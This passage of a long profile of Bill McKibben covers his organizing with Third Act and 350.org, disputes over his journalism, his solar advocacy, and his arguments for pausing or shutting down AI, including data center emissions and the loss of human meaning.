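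The banks have not changed their lending as he wanted. Customers can embarrass a bank, but Third Act hasn't yet made lending to oil companies unprofitable. The big American banks left an international alliance for cutting the emissions they finance around the start of 2025, and campaigners' own tally showed that the world's largest banks lent more to fossil fuel companies in 2024 than the year before.

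Third Act's election work is more conventional. Members write to voters and help high school students register, and in 2024 they toured swing states. The effect is hard to separate from everything else in a national campaign. In 2026 the group also began opposing data centers, and McKibben spent that fall on what he called an "endless" organizing tour.

### 350.org without its founder

350.org took in $16.9 million in the year to September 2025 and spent $21.9 million, according to its *Consolidated Financial Report* (2026). Its net assets fell to $4.7 million, from $13 million two years earlier. Just over half of its income came from individual donors and most of the rest from foundations.

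At that point 350.org had 164 permanent staff in 29 countries and 407 local groups. In January 2025 Anne Jellema succeeded May Boeve, one of the students who founded the group, as executive director. Jellema (2025), in *Time for Change*, announced that the group would cut about 30 percent of its staff and work in fewer countries, blaming falling income. Colman (2025), in *Green group 350.org suspends US operations*, reported that it was suspending its American programmes and keeping three US positions. By July 2026 its staff page, *Team* (2026), listed 79 people, well below what a 30 percent cut would have left, so either the page is incomplete or the group has kept shrinking.

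Biographies disagree about McKibben's role at 350.org, partly because the organization describes it inconsistently. Its annual report lists him beside the board as "Emeritus". The staff page puts him under the same heading but calls him "Founder and Senior Advisor", in an outdated biography that gives *Falter* as his latest book. The Nation's "founder and senior adviser emeritus" fits best, since the title is honorary and Jellema runs the organization.

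### Reporting on his own campaigns

McKibben kept writing for magazines while organizing, and Nisbet objects that he used his standing as a journalist to start movements that he then led. The Rolling Stone article is the obvious example, since the speaking tour began within months. Nisbet also wonders how many of the pipeline protesters knew that McKibben envisioned a future of small farms, local economies and little travel.

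The second worry isn't very strong, because people can oppose a pipeline together without agreeing on what the world should look like afterwards. McKibben's remarks about Jonathan Schell, his old colleague at The New Yorker, offer something like an answer to the first. McKibben said that Schell's writing against nuclear weapons freed him from "the twin straitjackets of 'objective reporting' and 'punditry.'" On this view, a reporter who has studied a subject and reached a conclusion should say so, and readers who know his position can allow for it.

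That defence depends on readers knowing about his involvement. In *How Bill McKibben Lost the Plot*, a 2025 review in The New Atlantis, Ted Nordhaus writes that McKibben is "essentially covering himself", and gives an example in which readers weren't told. In October 2023 McKibben wrote a New Yorker column about whether Biden should permit new terminals for exporting natural gas. It featured a study by Robert Howarth of Cornell, who had calculated that methane leaks make exported gas worse for the climate than coal. According to Nordhaus, Howarth had released the study before peer review because McKibben asked him to, for use in the campaign against the terminals, and the column didn't mention this.

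Biden paused new approvals the following January. A journal published a revised version of the study in 2024 that kept the comparison to coal, though other researchers still dispute Howarth's leakage estimates. None of this affects whether the complaint is valid. Nordhaus is also a campaigner, and a think tank he helped found has opposed McKibben's approach for years, but if his account is accurate, the New Yorker's readers should have had the information.

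### Here Comes the Sun

In *Here Comes the Sun* (2025), McKibben asks people to build things, after spending most of his career asking them to stop things. He told Inside Climate News, in *One Big, Shining Beacon for Climate Hope*, that he wrote the book because "I felt like I had a scoop". The scoop was that solar power had become cheaper than fossil fuel early in the 2020s, and that by 2024 clean sources made up about 95 percent of the world's new generating capacity. He spent part of his advance on Sun Day, a national day of events in September 2025. His tactics followed from solar's low price. He told Common Dreams that it is easier to get politicians to say yes to clean energy than no to dirty energy.

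Nisbet argued in 2013 that wind and solar were unlikely to change the world's dependence on fossil fuels. His forecast has proved poor for electricity, since renewables overtook coal as the largest source in 2025, but more accurate for energy as a whole, about 80 percent of which still comes from fossil fuels.

Nordhaus makes two objections to the book's economics. The first is that figures for new capacity make solar look more productive than it is, because capacity is a plant's maximum output and solar panels average only about a quarter of that over a year. The second is that cheap panels don't make electricity cheap if the grid also needs batteries, power lines and backup plants. He points out that the investment bank Lazard, whose cost estimates McKibben cites, also published a chart in which those extra costs erase solar's advantage. Nordhaus also asks why anyone would need to march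 for solar if it were really the cheapest option.

McKibben's manifesto of November 2026 gives a decent answer to that question. He wrote it the day after the COP31 climate talks in Turkey collapsed, but he was more worried by an International Energy Agency forecast that the world will keep installing solar panels at the present rate until 2040. The agency has wrongly predicted a plateau many times, but this time China, which accounts for about half of the recent growth, is slowing down. McKibben accepts that markets alone might get the world onto clean energy in about forty years. He thinks the planet would be "broken" by then, so the purpose of marching is to speed up the transition.

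He also insists that going faster is possible, which can be roughly checked with two figures from the manifesto. People use about 14 terawatts of power on average, and the world's factories can now make about 1.5 terawatts of solar panels a year. Running at a quarter of their capacity on average, those panels would yield a little under 0.4 terawatts, so replacing everything with solar alone would take some 37 years with every factory at full output. Wind would shorten that, as would electric motors and heat pumps, which need much less energy than the engines and boilers they replace. Even so, the estimate, which leaves out batteries, suggests less room to go faster than his tone implies.

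The version that Common Dreams ran, *Out of the Failure of COP31, Switch to the Sun* (2026), includes a summary of his four reasons for hurrying, which omit the independence of nature: fossil fuels are expensive, deadly and unhealthy, and they lead to war.

### Has he given up on limits?

Some environmentalists think McKibben has changed sides. In *Deep Economy* (2007), he wrote that economies had grown too large and that people needed to start "building them back down". Now he wants to replace the same economy's energy supply while it keeps running. The New Republic's *Bill McKibben’s Far-Too-Sunny Outlook for Solar Power* says he has converted to the belief that technology can make growth green, and argues that he could have promoted solar power while still making the case for using less.

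In *How to Stop Worrying and Love the Bulldozer*, Max Wilbert objects to the construction that McKibben supports. In 2023 Wilbert sat on an excavator at Thacker Pass in Nevada, where Paiute and Shoshone elders were leading a protest against a lithium mine. At about the same time, Mother Jones ran a cover essay in which McKibben asked progressives to say yes to solar panels, wind turbines and "mines to extract lithium". Wilbert cites the sociologist Richard York, who found that each unit of energy from non-fossil sources had displaced less than a quarter of a unit of fossil energy. If that still holds, the mines do their damage and the emissions continue. But York studied the decades before cheap solar, when non-fossil energy mostly meant dams and nuclear plants. China's emissions fell by three percent in the third quarter of 2026, which is early evidence that large amounts of solar can displace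 more fossil energy than York found.

McKibben replies in the book that he is acting like an emergency room doctor, who saves the patient first and leaves lifestyle advice for later. He hopes clean energy will buy time for the changes he used to write about, and he admits he is so scared of the climate crisis that he "may bend too far" in defending the mining.

McKibben could have given a better reply by using the distinction he drew in *The End of Nature* between local damage, such as a mine causes, and a changed atmosphere. Someone who cares about the independence of nature can accept some local damage to stop damage that reaches everywhere. This argument doesn't help the people who live at Thacker Pass, and it doesn't justify using more energy than people need.

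McKibben has lost some of his confidence in restraint. Spodek (2025), in *One of the most important statements of environmentalism*, quotes a line from McKibben's new book, "People simply do not change their desires that fast." In 1989 McKibben had presented restraint as what set people apart from beavers. The two positions are compatible if giving up something people already use every day, like cheap energy, is harder than refusing something hardly anyone has yet.

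## His arguments about artificial intelligence

Hardly anyone used a chatbot when McKibben published *Falter* in 2019, so a society could still refuse AI without giving up much. The book's subtitle asks whether "the human game," his term for everything people do together, has begun to play itself out. He told The Intercept that he called it a game because it has no goal outside itself. People want only to keep playing and to play well, which means living with dignity and making sure that others can too. Climate change was shrinking the area where people could live, and he feared that AI and genetic engineering might leave no human beings to continue the game.

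In the same interview, McKibben said that fears of machines killing people "may or may not be real", and that they worried him less than the loss of the choices and activities that give people their sense of who they are. He told Scientific American that even if AI works as intended, the result will be "the supplanting of human beings as the measure of meaning". When the interviewer suggested that this was alarmist, he replied that people had said the same about his climate warnings for years, which is a reason to hear him out but isn't evidence about AI.

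### From "may or may not be real" to "pull the plug"

McKibben feared losing control of AI before ChatGPT existed. In Heim's *Why climate activist Bill McKibben is concerned about AI and genetic engineering* (2019), an interview for The Christian Century, he said that self-improving machines would soon "outstrip our ability to control them" and asked why anyone expected them to have our interests at heart. But AI still felt "more peripheral" to him than climate change because it was "not as far along", he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Bill McKibben on how humans’ disconnection from nature is harming the environment*.

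McKibben's *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient* came out in March 2023, on the day an open letter began circulating that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He supported the letter, comparing its backer Elon Musk to a stopped clock, and went further, writing that people should try to shut the technology down before it did deep damage. He also misstated his most alarming statistic, making it much less worrying than the original. He wrote that 10 percent of the people inventing these systems thought AI might wipe out humanity. His source, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, had reported that the median expert in a 2022 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10 percent.

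Two months later he signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't mention climate change. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who run two of the companies that build the most capable AI models.

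In *A human environmentalism* (October 6, 2026), McKibben argues that people should "pull the plug" on AI as far as they still can. His reasons include the possible deaths of billions, pollution and lost jobs. He then compares the loss of meaning to nature's loss of independence, a "sadness beneath the fear". In 2019, he had treated the loss of meaning as the deeper worry and disaster as a possibility.

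It is less clear what pulling the plug involves. When Common Dreams reprinted the essay as *We Need a Human Environmentalism to Fight AI's Assault on Meaning* (2026), its summary suggested either putting the technology in the service of humanity or putting it "in a box". Those are very different policies, and his arguments don't all support the same one.

### What is the hurry?

In his 2023 essay, McKibben asks why anyone needs AI soon. He points out that the sun will last for billions of years, so a species that avoids destroying itself has plenty of time. If ordinary research takes an extra generation or two to work out the structure of every protein, some patients will die waiting for a drug, but he writes that "erring on the side of avoiding extinction seems mathematically sound". This fits his idea of the human game, in which the only aim is to keep playing, so getting somewhere sooner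 gains little compared with what would be lost if the game ended.

In a hypothetical example, a 20-year delay in developing more advanced AI leads to 1 million additional deaths a year, or 20 million in total. That is 0.25 percent of a world population of 8 billion. The delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points, even without counting future generations.

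Other assumptions raise the threshold. If the disaster would kill a billion people, which McKibben gives as Bill Gates's best guess, the delay has to make it two percentage points less likely. If AI would save 10 million lives a year, about as many as cancer now takes, the delay has to make extinction 2.5 points less likely. Even 2.5 points is well below the risk some people in the industry see. McKibben quotes an Anthropic scientist who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

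The value of a delay depends on how much it lowers the risk, and a large risk could be just as large 20 years later. People would have to use the time to learn how to control these systems or to agree on rules for them. BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) quotes a critic of the pause letter who asked how much more anyone would know after six months, and whether Chinese companies would stop too. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how the people most worried about extinction would answer. They consider six months far too short but better than nothing, and think it will be safe to continue only when researchers understand the systems well enough to explain mathematically why. McKibben sets no such condition for resuming. He may never want development to resume, but then people would continue to die because of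 slower medical progress long after the first 20 years.

He also underestimated how useful AI would be. In 2023 he treated protein folding as the best case and thought that most other uses were "trivial, or worse". He called the protein program "Deep Mind", which is the name of the company. The program, AlphaFold, had already predicted about 200 million structures by then. Early in 2026, in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, McKibben still called AI's usefulness "a very open question" and respectfully discussed the researcher Gary Marcus's view that language models might be near the limit of their abilities.

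In November 2026, people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof itself won't cure anyone, but models that can find one like it may well speed up medical research too.

Progress like this means more would be lost by a delay, but it also makes the danger more believable, since people may find it harder to supervise a system that outperforms specialists. A pause in training would do much less harm than a shutdown, because doctors would keep the models they already have and miss only the benefits of better ones. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would not have affected AlphaFold, which is a specialised tool and not a more powerful GPT-4. McKibben conceded that drug research would slow, but the letter he was defending would mostly have avoided this.

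### Cartoons, theorems and chess

McKibben writes in the October 2026 essay that "we have been defined by our limitations, and our struggles against them," and he thinks AI's makers are promising to remove those limitations. In what he calls the most trivial example he can think of, chatbots had been producing imitation New Yorker cartoons with the signatures of real cartoonists. One of them, Jason Adam Katzenstein, saw an attempt to do without people who "cost money and take time". McKibben agreed, but he was more bothered that something else was taking over a small, delightful part of human life. He had known many of the cartoonists, and he thinks readers got through *The End of Nature* in the magazine partly because of the funny drawings around it. Software keeps offering to write his letters, and he refuses because "the point is the doing".

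His own examples show a problem with this. In 2023 he wrote that people lose themselves in art or chess by working at the limit of their own ability, whatever it is. People kept playing chess after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million members in 2022. He also wrote that if finishing a marathon quickly were the goal, runners could just drive. Cars have been faster than runners for more than a century, and that didn't spoil the marathon he ran in Ottawa. The genetic changes he imagined in *Enough* would have altered the runner's own limits, but an AI model that draws better than everyone doesn't alter an amateur's.

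Mathematics is a better case for him. A chess player gets a new game every time, but people can prove a theorem for the first time only once. If a model takes an afternoon to solve a problem that a mathematician has spent five years on, she can still enjoy the proof, but nobody needs hers any more. McKibben quotes a letter by prominent mathematicians that describes another possible loss. Years of training used to produce both answers and people who understood them well enough to ask new questions, but AI can now supply the answers without producing the people. The mathematicians ask how to keep sight of what the work was for. That is a question about how to use AI, but McKibben takes it as a reason to stop.

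The comparison with chess is also weak because very few people make a living at chess, and the game survives because amateurs love it. A subject that takes ten years to learn may not survive on amateurs' enthusiasm.

So the threat is less to struggle itself than to struggles that other people need and pay for. That affects many people, but a government could partly deal with it by paying people to learn mathematics or draw cartoons.

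### Gas turbines and landfills

A typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to an International Energy Agency estimate that The Nation (2026) quotes, and the largest ones under development would use 20 times that. In his early 2026 essay, McKibben was unsure how many of them companies would build, because developers ask to connect to the grid in several places at once. One estimate put the requests at five to ten times the number of real projects. He was more certain that developers were installing their own gas turbines because grid operators couldn't add power plants fast enough. He supported a moratorium on new data centers, which Third Act's organizing director was promoting in New York State.

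By September he was calling a data center "a device for burning natural gas". His *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation* (2026) cites a forecast that data centers will burn 15 billion more cubic feet of gas a day by 2035, more than any country now uses except the United States, Russia, China and Iran. Two weeks later, in *Welcome to the Plunderdome* (2026), he attacked Amazon for adding smoking chimneys to its facilities after its founder, Jeff Bezos, had paid to name a hockey arena "Climate Pledge".

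Al Gore thinks this gets the proportions wrong. He said that September that uncovered landfills emit many times as much as all AI data centers combined, and a report from his investment firm found that air conditioning adds more to energy demand. The forecast McKibben cites supports Gore on the global scale. Burning that much extra gas would release about 300 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, which is about 6 percent of current U.S. emissions from energy use but only 0.6 percent of the world's 50 billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions.

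McKibben grants this in *Hold my (warm) beer* (2026) but gives reasons for caring anyway. He writes that data centers have got people talking about air pollution, and cites a Reuters report that Musk's company xAI installed 59 gas turbines in Tennessee without federal clean air permits, near mostly Black neighborhoods that already have high rates of lung disease. In Oregon, data centers took about 23 percent of the electricity sold in 2025 and directly employed 2,630 people. Two former Microsoft employees calculated that oil companies' use of AI to find and extract more oil and gas could cause 3.3 to 13.3 times as much climate pollution as powering the data centers.

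The Tennessee and Oregon figures are good reasons for neighbours to object, but they don't answer Gore, who was comparing totals for the planet. The oil study is an attempt to answer him, but it has the same difficulty as the Keystone campaign, because a barrel that AI helps to find may partly replace one that somebody else would have pumped. If the study's estimate is right, it is also a reason to stop selling AI to oil companies, which could be done without closing the data centers.

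As a remedy for the pollution, McKibben proposed early in 2026 that developers bring their own new clean energy if society decides it wants AI. So far they mostly haven't. In *Tech Kings vs. No Kings*, Solnit (2026) quotes a Guardian report on International Energy Agency forecasts in which data centers double their electricity use by 2030 and their emissions rise by 70 percent. Their power would get a little cleaner, but not nearly fast enough to offset the growth in use. A company could meet McKibben's condition, but running a data center entirely on solar power would not make AI safer or less harmful to cartoonists.

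### Who gets to decide

McKibben told The Intercept in 2019 that Silicon Valley's enthusiasts were "hip versions of the Koch brothers", the oil billionaires who had funded opposition to climate policy. He said both groups believed that nobody should question the decisions of the powerful. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had been "forced on us by some of the richest people on earth" and that standing up to them was a major, neglected reason people fought data centers.

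"Forced" is too strong for chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people choose to use, but it is about right for the risks. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't agreed to turbines next door, let alone a one-in-ten chance of extinction, and people who never use AI face the same dangers. But this is an argument for giving the public a say, and the public might accept the risks.

In November 2026, Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or slow data center construction, and more than a dozen Ohio towns voted for halts or restrictions, according to *AI: The Blue Wave & AI Data Centers* (Parekh, 2026). The three states have over 40 percent of the country's planned data center capacity. Parekh, who writes about the technology business, still expects the buildout to adapt rather than stop. A state that blocks data centers also can't easily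 keep out a model that a company trains somewhere else. Local vetoes are an awkward tool for McKibben, because American counties have used them to block many wind and solar farms.

### Choosing not to build

These arguments all depend on whether people can act together to turn a technology down. In the 2023 essay McKibben returned to the beavers of *The End of Nature*, added bees, and wrote that choosing not to build may be "our highest calling". He called restraint a gift that no other creature shares, "and perhaps" no machine. AI companies now train their models to refuse some requests that the models could carry out, so the claim about machines looks doubtful, unless trained refusals don't count as restraint. His case doesn't depend on that claim, though, because restraint need not be unique to people.

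As evidence, he wrote that people had so far "reined in" nuclear and biological weapons. The nuclear record supports him up to a point. John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But this restraint came after the bomb had been built and used, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Biological weapons are a worse precedent, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

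Governments have been better at limiting dangerous technologies when they could monitor one another. Enriching uranium takes large plants, and training the most capable AI models takes huge data centers full of chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors would have something to look for. But unlike warheads or anthrax, AI is useful to nearly everyone, which gives every country an added reason to keep developing it.

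Early in 2026, McKibben responded to the worry about China by saying that Chinese models seem to need less energy and that Chinese companies are open about how they work. Those differences may help with pollution and monopoly, but the openness makes it harder to refuse AI, since nobody can recall a model that people all over the world have already downloaded.

### When the labs asked to slow down

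In September 2026 the leaders of the AI industry suddenly began to support slowing their own research. A week earlier Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and warned that things were getting out of control. McKibben called the leaders' shift a "coordinated bout of cold feet", but he took it seriously because nothing like it had happened in forty years of fighting over the climate. He credited the resistance to data centers and "a few kids in the AI industry".

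The kids probably deserve more of the credit, since by his own account Coxon's resignation set off the uproar. The contrast with oil is also weaker than he suggests. In 2015 six European oil companies, including Shell and BP, publicly asked governments to put a price on carbon, then kept drilling. The AI companies have also carried on, and Solnit notes that Anthropic offered its shares to the public on November 19.

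McKibben hoped that a Democrat would take up AI and the climate together, and he drafted a campaign speech to show how. It starts with the price of groceries, gas and rent, then moves to larger questions, beginning with AI, which he describes as a technology nobody asked for. Bernie Sanders had been calling for a moratorium for months, but McKibben thought most of the party was still "nibbling around the edges".

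McKibben has not quite decided how the dangers of climate change and AI compare. In October he wrote that the greenhouse effect is "by far the biggest threat" the world has faced, but the same essay reports a serious chance that AI will kill most people within months or years. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, an essay addressed to climate campaigners, argues that AI is at least as dangerous and likely to arrive much sooner. If McKibben believes the estimates he quotes, it is hard to see why he ranks AI so far behind. He may be working on the problem he knows best. He told readers that an edition like the October one "won't be repeated often", and the next four posts listed in his newsletter, *The Crucial Years*, were about the climate, permits for energy projects, peace and the elections.
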